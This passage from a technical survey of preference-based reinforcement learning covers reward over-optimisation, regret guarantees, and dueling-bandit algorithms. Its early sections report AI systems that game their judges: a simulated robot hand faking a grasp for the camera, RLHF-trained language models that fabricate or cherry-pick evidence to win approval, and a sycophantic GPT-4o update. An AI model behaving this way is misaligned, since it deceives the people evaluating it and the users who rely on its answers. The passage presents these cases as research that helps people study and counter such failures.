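$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

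Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward under best-of-n rises until $d = 2.5$, then falls, returning to its starting level at $d = 5$. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

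Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced exploitation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at about the same distance from the starting model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, it would be only about 40% larger with 300,000 comparisons than with 600. More data therefore makes a learned reward safer to optimise, but with steeply diminishing returns.

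Methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without first learning a separate reward, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 prefers the answers of models trained this way.

Training on preferences can also lead a model to behave in ways that nobody preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that seemingly neutral comparisons can make a model more inclined to agree with its users, depending on which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation, about multiple-choice questions.

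### When the preferences reward appearances

The best-known early case involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People watched it from a single camera angle. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and people preferred those clips. A learned reward can predict such preferences perfectly and still lead to the wrong behaviour. Training reinforces whatever people prefer, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

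*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has a similar effect on text. A language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In one version, the researchers trained the model on a reward fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to judge whether the model was right.

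Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. After training with a different reward, learned specifically for this task, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing between two options. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for its answers.

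A parallel experiment with computer programs raised approval by 14.3 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness. The researchers rewarded programs that passed their two simplest tests, a written rule they chose because their judges checked programs in much the same way. A written reward can therefore also produce misleading work if it measures only what a hurried judge would check. The models were small and the time limits strict, so the figures may not apply to careful reviewers.

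#### The flattering GPT-4o update

The judges can also be a product's users, as in the GPT-4o update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The updated model showed *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

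The update combined several changes, including the reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The company had earlier said that it focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It hasn't published measurements of how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the launch also failed to prevent the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. User approval is a poor way to detect this problem, because a model that has learned to please users is likely to get their approval. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

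#### How much sycophancy comes from preferences

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward than the corrections. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

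Unlike the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, this effect does not require extreme optimisation. The standard training objective multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the results, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ now sets the strength of optimisation. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user and each earns one point more than a correction. The share of agreeing answers then rises for any positive $\beta$, reaching 52% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 73% when it is 1, so even weak optimisation makes the model less truthful.

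A reward model can favour flattery even if people don't, because it may not reflect their comparisons accurately. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the comparisons directly, using a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built from the judgements of people in five countries.

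Much of this preference for validating answers was reasonable, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's judges slightly favoured the less validating one. The preferences collected therefore depend heavily on who the judges are and what they are asked.

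There is also evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test three open language models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. After learning to imitate example answers, but before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. The largest later increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of opinions, occurred in OLMo 3 during a final stage that used checkable rewards.

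The study shows that a model's sycophancy is not, by itself, evidence that training on preferences caused it. But its models learned directly from fixed sets of preferences, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer optimises hard against a learned reward or users' ratings.

### What the remedies achieve

*Fresh comparisons* during training are the most direct remedy for a misread preference. If a person compares setting the cup down once with setting it down five times, her answer will contradict the reward model's confident prediction and cause a large correction. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, continued comparisons prevented the collapse that frozen rewards caused in three of nine games. Gao and colleagues predict that dividing the same total movement $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward for each, would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d\log k$, but they didn't test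 this. Fresh answers don't help if the judge is fooled each time. ChatGPT's users gave plenty of recent feedback, which probably made the flattery worse.

*Limits on movement* from the starting policy keep the agent near behaviour for which the learned reward is accurate, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early: the policy moved less far, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase of about 2.3. When people prefer flattery, a limit only reduces how much the model learns to flatter.

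An *ensemble* is a set of reward models fitted to the same preferences. Christiano and colleagues averaged the models' predictions, but a more cautious approach uses the lowest one. Suppose three models all give the ordinary slow run a return of 6, but give the run with five set-downs returns of 46, 12 and −3. The average of about 18 still favours the loophole, whereas the minimum of −3 is below 6 and so favours the ordinary run. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that such cautious methods almost eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n and improved the final result by up to 70%. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, because the models often share the same errors. For example, if the judges who supplied the preferences like flattery, all the models will learn to give it a high reward.

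*Penalties for a known fault* can cause other faults. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a learned reward with a deduction for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the deduction. The researchers then reviewed 30 published fixes for biased rewards and found none with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement with false beliefs just enough to keep it from increasing. This would need a reliable detector of such agreement, which the model might also learn to fool.

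*Help for the judge* is the remedy for behavior that only looks good. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which solved that problem. Helping people judge text is harder. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the judges could run the code and write their own tests, but the trained model still misled them. An automatic detector did no better than chance on these misleading answers, although it had identified deliberately sabotaged models almost perfectly. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people reviewing ChatGPT's code with the help of CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors, outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time. That result measures the quality of the reviews, not whether a model trained on them would mislead people less.

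### What changes without a written reward

Once someone notices a loophole, it is easier to close with preferences than with a written reward. The designer of a written reward has to find the rule that allowed the behaviour and rewrite it, which may create another loophole, whereas a judge only has to reject the behaviour. This advantage depends on people continuing to watch during training, and Ibarz and colleagues showed that much can go wrong when they stop.

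Learning from preferences can still produce unexpected behaviour, contrary to its supporters' broader claim. An agent that maximises a reward has the same incentive to exploit errors in that reward whether it is learned or written by hand. Errors in a learned reward are also harder to inspect, because they are in a network's weights instead of a few lines of code.

An agent that learns from preferences is rewarded partly for winning the judge's approval. A robotic vacuum cleaner trained this way can therefore gain reward by hiding dirt from the person judging it, as well as from its own camera. More capable agents may find more ways to do this, which makes the judge's approval weaker evidence that the task was done well. Tests therefore need evidence that wasn't used to reward the agent in training, such as known correct answers or a second camera covering places the judge can't see.

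## What theory could not guarantee before 2020

If a person's answers follow a simple choice model and are never swayed by appearances, an algorithm that learns from them may eventually find a good policy. But anyone planning to use it needs to know how many comparisons will be enough. Before 2020, researchers could answer this for a choice among a few fixed options, but they had no comparable answer for learning a policy in an unfamiliar environment.

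### Regret and kinds of guarantee

An algorithm's *regret* is the total value it loses by not following the best policy from the start. (In the choice model of Knox and colleagues, the word described a single clip rather than a whole learning process.) In the cup example, the best policy has a value of 6 and hurrying throughout has a value of 4.6, so every run of the hurrying policy adds 1.4 to the regret. Both runs in a comparison count, because the robot has to carry out both.

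A *finite-time guarantee* is a proved limit on regret or error after a stated amount of data. An *asymptotic guarantee* describes only what happens as the data grow without limit. Suppose algorithm A has a proved regret of at most $10\sqrt{T}$ after any number of runs $T$. After 10,000 runs, it has lost at most 1,000, or 0.1 per run on average. Algorithm B ignores the person and hurries for its first million runs, losing 1.4 million, then starts behaving like A. Nobody would want to use B, but its asymptotic guarantee is as good as A's because the early loss stays fixed while $\sqrt{T}$ keeps growing. That loss exceeds $10\sqrt{T}$ until about 20 billion runs.

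Other guarantees put an upper bound on the number of comparisons an algorithm needs to find an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Researchers call such an algorithm *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, the result is within 0.1 of the best at least 95% of the time, but it can be arbitrarily bad otherwise.

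*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains that regret depends on which options the algorithm tries, whereas a PAC guarantee counts every comparison equally. Regret is the better measure for an exoskeleton, because its user has to walk with every bad gait the algorithm tries. For a simulated robot, the number of comparisons matters more, because bad runs are harmless but each comparison takes a person's time.

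### Finding the best of a few options

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, gave the dueling bandit problem its name. Its main example is a search engine with $K$ built-in ranking methods, installed for a new customer. The engine can mix the results of two methods in one list and record which method's results the user clicks. Option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed but unknown probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta_{ij}$, where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the margin.

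Yue and colleagues assume that the options have a true order and that the margins are consistent with it in two ways. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then

$$\max(\Delta_{AB},\Delta_{BC})\;\le\;\Delta_{AC}\;\le\;\Delta_{AB}+\Delta_{BC}.$$

The left-hand condition is *strong stochastic transitivity*, and the right-hand one is the *stochastic triangle inequality*. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time, and the triangle inequality limits this to 80%. The logistic choice model always satisfies both conditions, and here it gives 78%.

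Under these conditions, Yue and colleagues proved that the lowest possible expected regret after $T$ comparisons is of order $(K/\Delta)\log T$, where $\Delta$ is the margin between the two best options. Their algorithm compares a current favourite with each of the other options in turn. It drops any option that is clearly worse and replaces the favourite when another option is clearly better. Ruling out an option with margin $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons, but each comparison adds only about $\Delta$ to the regret, so each option adds about $1/\Delta$ in total.

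For a PAC guarantee, the cost per option is about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, find a nearly best option with a knockout tournament. Their algorithm pairs the options at random, compares each pair many times and sends the winners to the next round. Its total number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

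and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. "Nearly best" means that the chosen option beats the best one at least $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ of the time.

The best option can still lose to a slightly worse one in an early round, and that one can lose to another in the next. By the triangle inequality, the final winner is worse than the best option by at most the sum of these small gaps in quality. The algorithm keeps the sum below $\varepsilon$ by comparing each pair more times in later rounds, when fewer pairs are left.

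Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The bound that gave 185 comparisons for an option that wins 60% of the time gives about 740 for one that wins 55% of the time. Doubling the number of options only doubles the total.

*Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017) showed that strong stochastic transitivity is enough to find a nearly best option with this many comparisons, without the triangle inequality. Ranking all the options under this condition alone can take far more comparisons, growing with $K^2$. With no conditions on the probabilities, even finding the best option can take a number of comparisons that grows with $K^2$.

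#### How realistic the conditions are

Strong stochastic transitivity can fail because people can be very sure about a small difference when it is the only one. Suppose run B is identical to run A except for a few extra drops on the carpet, so people prefer A to B 95% of the time. Run C takes a completely different route, and people prefer B to C 55% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to prefer A to C at least 95% of the time. But A is hardly different from B, so the true figure may be closer to 56%.

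*Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) calls the condition restrictive and often unrealistic. Researchers have weakened it in several ways. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) allows the margin between A and C to be smaller than the condition requires, by up to a fixed factor $\gamma$. In the example above, the margins are 0.45 and 0.06, so $\gamma$ would have to be at least 7.5. The number of comparisons in the paper's original PAC bound grows with $\gamma^6$, and the knockout tournament reduces this to $\gamma^2$.

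*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one, so the remaining options don't need a consistent order. Some recent work still assumes stronger conditions, including *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026).

### Why the results did not carry over to policies

The simplest way to use these results in PbRL is to treat every policy as an option. But the room with twenty stopping places and two speeds at each has over a million deterministic policies. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $K/\varepsilon^2$ is about 100 million comparisons, before including the constants in the bound. Most of these would be redundant. If two policies differ only at the last stop, a comparison involving one usually provides information about the other. A standard dueling bandit algorithm can't use this information because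 it treats the options as unrelated.

If each action in each state counted as an option, this room would have only 40 options. But a person who compares whole runs never compares two of these options directly. Xu and colleagues point out that her answer depends on the sum of the hidden rewards along each run, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

Novoseller and colleagues describe a related difficulty for proofs. An algorithm accumulates regret from both runs but learns about the rewards only from the difference between them. If the cup robot hurries throughout both runs without spilling, the two policies add 2.8 to the regret, but the runs contain the same steps. The person has no reason to prefer either, so her answer provides no information about the rewards. Existing regret proofs for similar bandit problems with numerical rewards assume that every attempt that adds regret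 contributes fully to learning, so Novoseller and colleagues could not reuse them.

The agent also has to reach a state before it can compare actions there. A bandit algorithm can choose any two options at any time, but to compare two ways of leaving a distant room, a robot must get to that room twice. If it reaches the room in one run out of 100, a single comparison takes about 200 runs. At first, it doesn't know which actions lead there. A simulator that can start a run in any state removes this obstacle, but many real tasks have no such simulator.

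In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation handles most of these difficulties at once. *Q-learning*, for example, uses it to estimate the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate closer to the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. PbRL has no observed reward to put into this update.

Rankings can't simply replace the values because, as with the chess symbols, weighing a risk requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. In 2012, the developers of preference-based policy iteration called a preference-based equivalent of the Bellman equation the "key missing link" for preference-based Q-learning.

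### A cycle of three policies

All the dueling bandit results above for finding a single best option assume that one exists. Xu and colleagues prove that policies can fail to meet even this requirement, although the person compares runs without ever making a mistake. In their example, the agent chooses one of three actions at the start, and chance determines the rest:

| Policy | Possible returns | Value | Which policy it beats |
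|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | Policy 2, in 52% of pairs |
| 1 | Always 0.02 | 0.02 | Policy 0, in 80% of pairs |
| 2 | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | Policy 1, in 60% of pairs |

The person always picks the run with the higher return. Policy 1 beats policy 0 whenever policy 0 returns 0.01, which happens 80% of the time. Policy 2 beats policy 1 whenever policy 2 returns 0.5, which happens 60% of the time. Policy 0 beats policy 2 if policy 0 returns 1 (20%), or if it returns 0.01 while policy 2 returns 0 (0.8 × 0.4 = 32%), for a total of 52%.

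The person's preferences between runs are consistent, since she ranks the five possible returns in the order 1, 0.5, 0.02, 0.01, 0. The cycle appears only when an algorithm turns these preferences into win rates for policies. Collecting more answers would make the win rates more accurate, but the cycle would remain. Counting how many rivals each policy beats doesn't help either, because every policy beats one and loses to one.

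The values do have a clear order, with policy 2 first, policy 0 second and policy 1 last. Two of the three comparisons contradict this order. The one with the widest margin favours policy 1 over policy 0, even though policy 0 is worth about ten times as much. The comparisons are misleading because answers without mistakes contain no information about the size of a difference.

This is worse than the cup example, where a dueling bandit algorithm would settle on the hurrying policy, which won most of its comparisons despite having the lowest value. Here the algorithm cannot settle on any single policy, only on a random mixture of them. Even perfect judgement of individual runs is therefore not enough to identify the policy with the highest value. Xu and colleagues instead assume a direct link between the win rates of policies and their values.

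### What earlier algorithms had proved

In 2014, Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved a finite-time guarantee for one part of their evolutionary search, the selection step. The search allows preferences between policies to be cyclic. Given $K$ policies and enough runs, the selection step has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of picking the policies that beat the most others.

The required number of runs grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest relevant margin. The margin between policies 0 and 2 in the cycle is 0.02, so establishing which wins more often takes 25 times as many runs as a margin of 0.1 would. The theorem doesn't apply if two policies are exactly equal.

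This guarantee covers a single round of selection among policies the search has already generated. It doesn't establish that repeated rounds lead to the best policy overall, or how many rounds that would take. It also concerns how many rivals a policy beats, which can be a poor measure of its value.

In 2019, Novoseller and colleagues published a guarantee for learning a whole policy, and they knew of no earlier one. Successful experiments with Atari games, simulated robots and real robot arms had shown how particular algorithms performed on particular tasks, but they didn't provide a bound that someone could apply to a new task before collecting data.

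### Dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller and colleagues called their algorithm *dueling posterior sampling*. It builds on an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning with numerical rewards and on Self-Sparring, a dueling bandit algorithm for which Sui and colleagues proved an asymptotic guarantee in 2017. Like the exoskeleton program CoSpar, it uses Thompson sampling, so it acts on random draws from the possibilities that remain plausible given its data.

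The algorithm keeps one probability distribution over how the environment behaves and another over the hidden reward for each action in each state. It repeats the following steps:

- Draw one complete set of transition probabilities and one complete set of rewards, and use value iteration to find the best policy for them.
- Draw a second set of each independently, and find the best policy for those.
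- Run both policies once and ask the person which run she prefers.
- Update the distribution over transitions from the states the agent visited, and the distribution over rewards from the person's answer.

Value iteration works here because each draw includes numerical rewards, even though the agent never observes any. Early on, the two draws usually differ a lot, and so do the two policies, which makes the comparison informative. As the distributions narrow, each policy becomes more likely to be the best one.

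#### From answers to rewards

In comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be the visit counts of the second run (one for each action in each state) minus those of the first. Let $y_i$ be $\tfrac12$ if the person prefers the second run and $-\tfrac12$ if she prefers the first. Under the linear choice model, the average of $y_i$ equals the difference between the two returns, once the rewards are suitably scaled. Estimating the rewards $\hat r$ then becomes a linear regression:

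$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i x_i x_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $M$ records which differences the comparisons have covered. The constant $\lambda$, which is at least 1, keeps the estimated rewards near zero until there is enough evidence to move them.

Suppose the cup robot walks slowly all the way in the first run. In the second, it walks slowly from the door and quickly from the middle, without spilling. The visit counts differ because the second run has one more quick step from the middle and one fewer slow step from there. If the person prefers the second run and $\lambda$ is 1, this answer sets the estimated reward for the quick step to 1/6 and the one for the slow step to −1/6. If the person compares the same pair 100 times and picks the second run 60 times, the estimates are about 0.05 and −0.05. Their difference of about 0.1 matches the amount by which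 the second run's 60% share exceeds one half.

The estimated reward for setting the cup down stays at 0 because both runs include that step. But the algorithm also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and these 100 answers haven't made this one any more certain. When it next draws a set of rewards, it may therefore draw a high or a low one for setting the cup down. This also leads the agent to explore, because the reward for an action it has rarely tried remains uncertain, and the algorithm eventually draws a reward high enough to make the agent try it.

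#### The regret bound

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Novoseller and colleagues proved that regret after $T$ steps in the environment grows at an asymptotic rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

The result holds with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a setting of the regression. It bounds regret averaged over all the tasks that the algorithm's starting distributions allow, not the regret on each task. The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps double the regret and halve the average loss per step. For six states and two actions, the rate is about $10\sqrt{T}$.

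The proof relies on the *information ratio*, which is the square of the expected loss in one round divided by the information that the round provides about which policy is best. If this ratio has an upper limit, the algorithm can lose a lot in a round only if it also learns a lot. The amount left to learn is also limited, so the total loss can't grow too fast.

This way of counting avoids the problem of having too many policies. If runs last $h$ steps and the policy can depend on the step, there are at most $A^{Sh}$ deterministic policies, but identifying one takes at most $Sh\log A$ of information. Similarly, 20 bits are enough to identify one of the million policies in the room with twenty stopping places. The difficulty of learning here depends on those 20 bits, whereas for a dueling bandit algorithm that treats each policy as a separate option, it depends on the million policies.

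#### Why the guarantee was only asymptotic

If the transition probabilities are known in advance, the information ratio is at most $SA/2$ in every round. When the agent has to learn them, Novoseller and colleagues could prove this bound only asymptotically, once the sampled transition probabilities have converged to the true ones. They proved that the sampled probabilities converge, but not how long this takes.

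Another part of the proof depends on convergence. It starts with a simpler problem in which one of the two policies is always drawn from the same distribution. For that problem, knowing the transitions would be enough to give a finite-time guarantee. In the actual algorithm, the distributions of both policies change as it learns, and the proof relies on them eventually converging. Knowing the transitions would therefore remove one reason the result was asymptotic, but extending the full result to finite time would take further work.

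Novoseller and colleagues argue that the limitation is reasonable in practice. The agent observes every transition directly but has to infer the rewards from single-bit answers, so it should learn the transitions much faster. This is plausible in a small environment where every state is easy to reach, but less convincing if important states are hard to reach. Suppose a task requires one correct choice out of two at each of 20 steps, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chose at random would reach the end in only about one run in a million, so it might need millions of runs to observe what happens there.

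Xu and colleagues raise this objection more generally, warning that the amount of data needed before the estimates converge could grow exponentially with the length of a run. The asymptotic result does not rule this out. They also found the sampling so slow to compute that the method was practical only for environments with a few states.

In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved a finite-time guarantee for posterior sampling with unknown transitions and numerical rewards, bounding its expected regret by a term of order $hS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}$. But no proof yet handled both unknown transitions and learning from differences between runs.

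#### Experiments

Novoseller and colleagues tested their algorithm in three kinds of simulated environment. In RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, the agent can easily find a small reward by always choosing one action, but the best policy is always to choose the other. The other tests used randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions, and the valley task with the underpowered car, simplified to 100 states. A program compared the runs using the true rewards, with various amounts of noise.

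Over 100 repetitions of each experiment, the algorithm clearly outperformed EPMC, an earlier preference-based method by Wirth and Fürnkranz, and was competitive with posterior sampling that received the true reward at every step. But EPMC was not a demanding baseline, because it explores by choosing some of its actions at random. It also assumes that the two runs in a comparison start in the same state, whereas the car started each run in a random state.

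The theory only roughly predicted which version worked best. Novoseller and colleagues tried two alternatives to linear regression for inferring rewards, both using Gaussian processes, a more flexible statistical model. These often did better, although the regret proof doesn't cover them. The algorithm also worked when answers followed a logistic model and when runs varied in length, though the proof doesn't allow for either.

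In RiverSwim, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with almost perfect ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly noiseless preferences made it harder to escape the policy that collects the small reward. An occasional wrong answer can thus help an algorithm that has settled on a policy too early, unless it already has a reliable way to explore.

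## The first finite-time guarantees

Xu and colleagues proved a finite-time guarantee in 2020 by not estimating the hidden rewards. Their algorithms run a dueling bandit in each state, with the actions as its options, and combine the winning actions into a policy. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) credits this work with the first finite-time analysis of PbRL. The guarantee requires a relationship between win rates and values that rules out cycles like the one among the three policies.

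In this set-up, every run lasts $H$ steps and has a return between 0 and 1. There are $A$ actions and $S$ states, and each state can occur at only one step of a run. A room that the robot might enter at step 2 or step 3 therefore counts as two states. The goal is to find an *ε-optimal* policy, one whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

### Assumption 1

Let $\phi_s(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the margin by which policy $\pi_1$ beats $\pi_2$ from state $s$, which is the probability that the person prefers a run of $\pi_1$ to a run of $\pi_2$, minus ½. Assumption 1 requires a constant $C_0>0$ such that, whenever $\pi_1$ has the higher value from $s$,

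$$\phi_s(\pi_1,\pi_2)\;\ge\;C_0\,\big[v_{\pi_1}(s)-v_{\pi_2}(s)\big].$$

The better policy must win more than half the time, and its margin above half must be at least proportional to the difference in value. If $C_0$ is 0.25, a policy worth 0.2 more than another must win at least 55% of their comparisons. The policy with the highest value then beats every worse one, so the Condorcet winner is also the policy the designer wants.

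Xu and colleagues prove that the assumption holds under the linear choice model, where the margin for each pair of runs is a constant times the difference in return. The average margin is therefore the same constant times the difference in value. The assumption also holds in a deterministic environment if the better run reliably wins by some margin, because each policy produces only one run, so comparing runs amounts to comparing policies.

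Outside these two cases it can easily fail. In the cup example, a person who always picks the run with the higher return prefers the slow run only 36% of the time, although walking slowly is the better policy. If she follows the logistic model, the figure is 44% at temperature 1, still below half, and 55% at temperature 5. Noise helps here because she then judges a spill much more reliably than a few seconds saved, so the win rate begins to reflect how bad a spill is.

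A logistic choice model therefore does not guarantee Assumption 1, as the three-policy cycle also shows. Xu and colleagues sometimes set the temperature to 0.001 in their experiments. The smallest difference between two returns in the cycle is 0.01, ten times that temperature, so the person would pick the lower return at most about once in 22,000 comparisons. The win rates would still round to 80%, 60% and 52%, and the cycle would remain.

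At temperature 1, the cycle disappears. Policy 2 beats policy 0 in 52.4% of comparisons and policy 1 in 56.9%, and policy 0 beats policy 1 in 54.3%, which matches the order of their values. But even at this temperature, the assumption can fail for policies of nearly equal value. Suppose one policy always returns 0.1, and another returns 1 in 10.3% of runs and 0 otherwise. The second policy has a slightly higher value (0.103) but wins only 49.93% of comparisons. A mistake this small would hardly matter if $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, but the theorems don't cover it, and Xu and colleagues leave the case where the assumption holds only approximately to future work.

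### With a simulator: PPS

*Preference-based policy search* (PPS) needs a simulator that can start a run in any state. Like dynamic programming, it works backward from the last step:

- In each state at the last step, run a dueling bandit algorithm to find the best action.
- To compare two actions, start one run with each from that state and ask the person which run she prefers.
- Make the winning action the policy for that state.
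- Move back one step and repeat. After the first action, both runs follow the policy already chosen for the later steps.

Suppose a person compares runs of the cup robot according to the linear model, with a slope of 0.04. From the middle of the room, starting slowly is worth 8 and starting quickly is worth 7, so the slow action wins 54% of comparisons and PPS keeps it. At the door, walking slowly is then worth 6 and walking quickly 5.4, so the slow action wins 52.4% of comparisons and PPS finds the best policy. If the person instead always picks the run with the higher return, walking quickly wins 80% of comparisons in the middle and then 71% at the door, and PPS finds the worst of the four deterministic policies.

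PPS resembles preference-based policy iteration, which also compares actions by playing out runs. But PPS fixes the policy for later steps first, so improving the policy never makes earlier comparisons out of date.

PPS also avoids treating each policy as a separate option. A problem with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, but PPS uses only 20 bandits with four options each.

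### Why the errors add up to at most ε

Each bandit finds an action that is nearly best, and the policy contains one such action for every state. The proof has to show that these small errors don't add up to a large one.

PPS tells each bandit algorithm to find an action that the best one beats by a margin of at most $C_0\varepsilon/H$. By Assumption 1, choosing this action instead of the best one costs at most $\varepsilon/H$ in value. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, then gives the total loss of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

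$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^*}\big[v(s_h;\,\pi^*\text{ at step }h,\text{ then }\hat\pi)-v(s_h;\,\hat\pi)\big].$$

The lemma adds up the gains from replacing the learned policy with the best one, one step at a time. For the cup robot, suppose $\hat\pi$ hurries throughout. Walking slowly from the door and hurrying afterwards is worth 5, a gain of 0.4 over the 4.6 for hurrying from the start. In the middle, the best action is worth 8 and the quick one 7, a gain of 1. The total is 1.4, the difference between the best policy's value of 6 and the learned policy's 4.6.

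In PPS, no term exceeds $\varepsilon/H$, so the $H$ terms add up to at most $\varepsilon$. This precision requires more comparisons. A bandit with $A$ options needs on the order of $A/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, so an accuracy of $\varepsilon/H$ takes $H^2$ times as many. Over all $S$ states, the total is on the order of $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$.

### Without a simulator: PEPS

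*Preference-based exploration and policy search* (PEPS) has no simulator, so the robot first has to reach each state where the algorithm needs a comparison. For each of these states in turn, PEPS defines an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the state and 0 otherwise. EULER, an existing algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning, then uses this reward to learn to reach the state as often as possible.

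Because the artificial reward is a known number, the Bellman equation applies again, and the person doesn't have to judge any runs while the robot learns to reach the target state. When the robot gets there, PEPS tries one of the two actions selected by the bandit algorithm for comparison, then follows the policy chosen for later steps. After two arrivals, it has a pair of runs to show the person.

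EULER has its own finite-time guarantee, so the practice needed to reach a state grows polynomially with the number of states and steps. Novoseller and colleagues had no such bound for dueling posterior sampling.

The proof ignores any state that no policy can reach with probability at least $\varepsilon/2S$. With $S=20$ states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that threshold is one run in 400. Since a return can't exceed 1, wrong actions in all the ignored states together lower the expected return by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Errors in the remaining states may lower it by up to another $\varepsilon/2$.

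There are two ways to share it. PEPS can demand the same accuracy in every state and stop asking about a state once the bandit algorithm has reached it. Alternatively, it can set no target and compare actions for as long as the practice runs last, which produces better answers for states the robot reaches often. This is a sensible use of effort, because a mistake in a rarely visited state costs little. If $\mu(s)$ is the highest probability with which any policy reaches $s$, the accuracy this version needs in terms of value is

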